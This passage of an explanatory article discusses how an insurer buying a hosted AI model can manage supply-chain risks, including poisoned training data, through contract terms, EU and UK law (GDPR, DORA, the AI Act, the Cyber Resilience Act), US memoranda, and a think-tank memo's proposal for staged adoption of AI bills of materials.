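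The agencies make a better suggestion elsewhere in the sheet, which is that curators and developers should ideally attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence that these work, such as test results. The insurer could ask the hosted-model vendor which reports of compromised data it checked, on what date, and how much deliberately planted poisoned data its filters caught in a test. It should also ask the vendor to promise to notify customers if it later finds a compromised source. That promise is probably more useful than the certificate, because poisoned data is often discovered only after training, if at all.

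### What is already law

If the insurer is in the EU, the law requires many of the terms in its contract with the hosted-model vendor. Because the claim letters contain personal data, Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation allows the vendor to process them only under a binding contract and on the insurer's documented instructions. The contract must allow audits and require the vendor to delete or return the data when the service ends. UK law has the same rule.

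The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to most insurers since January 2025. It requires their contracts with technology suppliers to cover the location of data, help with incidents and termination rights. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include audit access and an exit plan. A supplier will probably accept these terms more readily if an insurer cites the Act rather than voluntary guidance, because the supplier can't serve other EU insurers without similar terms.

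The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Under Article 10, providers of these systems must manage their training, validation and test data, including its origin, labelling and cleaning. Article 15 requires suitable measures against data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. Annex IV requires technical documentation that includes the provenance of the data. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that this doesn't amount to requiring an AIBOM.

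Article 25 requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. It exempts publishers of free and open-source tools and components, but not publishers of general-purpose models. Read literally, it could require the publisher of a popular open-weight model to make an agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on it, which seems impractical.

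An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The listed uses include risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims handling. The insurer's claims system is therefore probably not high-risk, though the insurer should get legal advice before relying on this. The answer would change if the insurer later used the same model to set health insurance premiums.

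Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Article 53 requires developers to document the model, give information to firms that build systems on it, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models must publish the summary but are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. The publisher of the insurer's model may therefore have to give the insurer only the summary, which won't list every web page and so can't show whether a particular poisoned page was in the data.

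The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware products sold in the EU. Manufacturers will have to produce an SBOM, check the third-party components they build in, including open-source ones, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Under the Act as adopted, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours.

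Volunteers who publish open-source software outside any commercial activity have no duties under the Act. Foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties than manufacturers and face no fines. This puts most of the burden on the company that sells the finished product. The Act therefore helps the insurer with software it buys, but not with libraries it downloads for its own programs. The Act generally doesn't cover hosted services sold on their own. It is unclear whether it covers a file of model weights, because it defines software as computer code.

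In January 2026 the White House budget office, in memorandum M-26-05, withdrew the government-wide requirement for software suppliers to attest to secure development practices. Agencies may still ask for an attestation or an SBOM when they think the risk justifies it. An earlier memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, directs agencies to prohibit vendors from training commercial AI on non-public government data without explicit consent. These rules protect only federal agencies, so a private insurer has to negotiate for the same protection.

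| Voluntary recommendation | Binding counterpart |
|---|---|
| Limit the vendor's use of customer data | EU and UK data protection law, for personal data; US federal contracts, for non-public government data |
| Audit rights and continuity | EU financial rules, for insurers and similar firms |
| Record the sources of training data | AI Act, in detail for high-risk systems and as a public summary for general-purpose models |
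| Protect against data and model poisoning | AI Act, for high-risk systems |
| Provide an SBOM | Cyber Resilience Act, as part of a product's technical documentation |
| Provide an AIBOM | None in these laws |
| Certify that data has no known compromise | None in these laws |
| Publish hashes for model files | No general duty in these laws |

A company has to follow EN 304 223 only if a contract or a law requires it. ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones, but that deadline does not apply to companies.

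### How to get suppliers to produce AIBOMs

None of these laws requires AIBOMs, so suppliers will produce them only if they see some benefit. In their memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson consider two approaches. Industry and government could first agree on what an AIBOM must contain, or customers and regulators could start demanding one and leave the details to the market.

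Friedman and Leiserson think either approach could work, but that relying on only one is risky. The work on a common list could drag on and come to look like an academic exercise if no customers want AIBOMs. Without a common list, each customer might ask for something different, and the two think this would make industry more likely to fight the requirement than to help improve it.

The memo proposes a staged approach. Buyers would first require suppliers to know what is in their products and to answer questions about it. Meanwhile, a working group of developers, customers, researchers and government agencies would write the minimum elements of an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). The memo's model legislation would give an official 540 days to finish that list and another 180 days to make AIBOMs a condition of government contracts for AI systems, or about two years in total.

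The memo also has model wording for contractors, which the insurer could adapt for its vendor today. The wording requires the contractor to keep an inventory of the software, models, datasets, tools and services in its AI system. The inventory must allow a timely assessment of any new vulnerability or integrity problem, and an AIBOM is one acceptable form. But the contractor doesn't have to show the customer the inventory, so the insurer should add a right to see the relevant parts and a deadline for the vendor to answer questions.

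Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that a customer who never sees the inventory has to trust the supplier's word that it exists. They hope contract law and penalties for false claims to the government will discourage lying. Requiring suppliers to hand over an AIBOM would be easier to enforce, because a customer can quickly check whether the file exists and is well-formed. If the customer later found a component missing from the file, the omission could be a breach of contract. This is a good argument for eventually requiring the file, although a well-formed AIBOM can still be nearly empty.

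Cost is the most obvious objection. The memo accepts that unclear requirements could lead suppliers to spend too little on transparency, or too much on data that does little to reduce risk. It argues that a common format would let toolmakers automate the work and lower its cost. That is plausible, but Friedman and Leiserson don't estimate the cost of making an AIBOM, with or without such tools.

They also don't consider small suppliers separately, though the burden would probably be heaviest for them. Suppose a company with five employees and no compliance department sells a document-reading model to ten insurers. If each insurer sends its own questionnaire, the company has to fill in ten. A common format would let it produce one file for everyone. Agreeing on the contents of AIBOMs before customers demand them would therefore help small suppliers most.

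A small supplier also can't report what its own suppliers keep secret. If it built its product on a large developer's model, it may know the model's name, version and hash but nothing about the training data. Friedman and Leiserson would let it record the gap as a "known unknown". Buyers would have to accept such entries, or they would shut out small suppliers for secrecy those suppliers don't control.

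The memo says less about how to get buyers to use AIBOMs once they have them. It acknowledges that the files alone do little for a customer's security, and it leaves the development of uses to a second working group. Getting buyers to use the files could be harder than getting suppliers to deliver them, since the software companies that Williams and Migues studied had done even less to use their suppliers' SBOMs than to deliver their own. A legal requirement could make suppliers deliver more of these files without making buyers use them.

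Before signing, the insurer can test whether a vendor's inventory is usable by sending the vendor the name and version of a library with a known flaw and asking whether the hosted service contains it. A vendor that replies within hours and can explain how it checked probably has a working inventory, even if it has never produced an AIBOM. If the answer takes three weeks, the insurer should expect a similar delay during a real attack.
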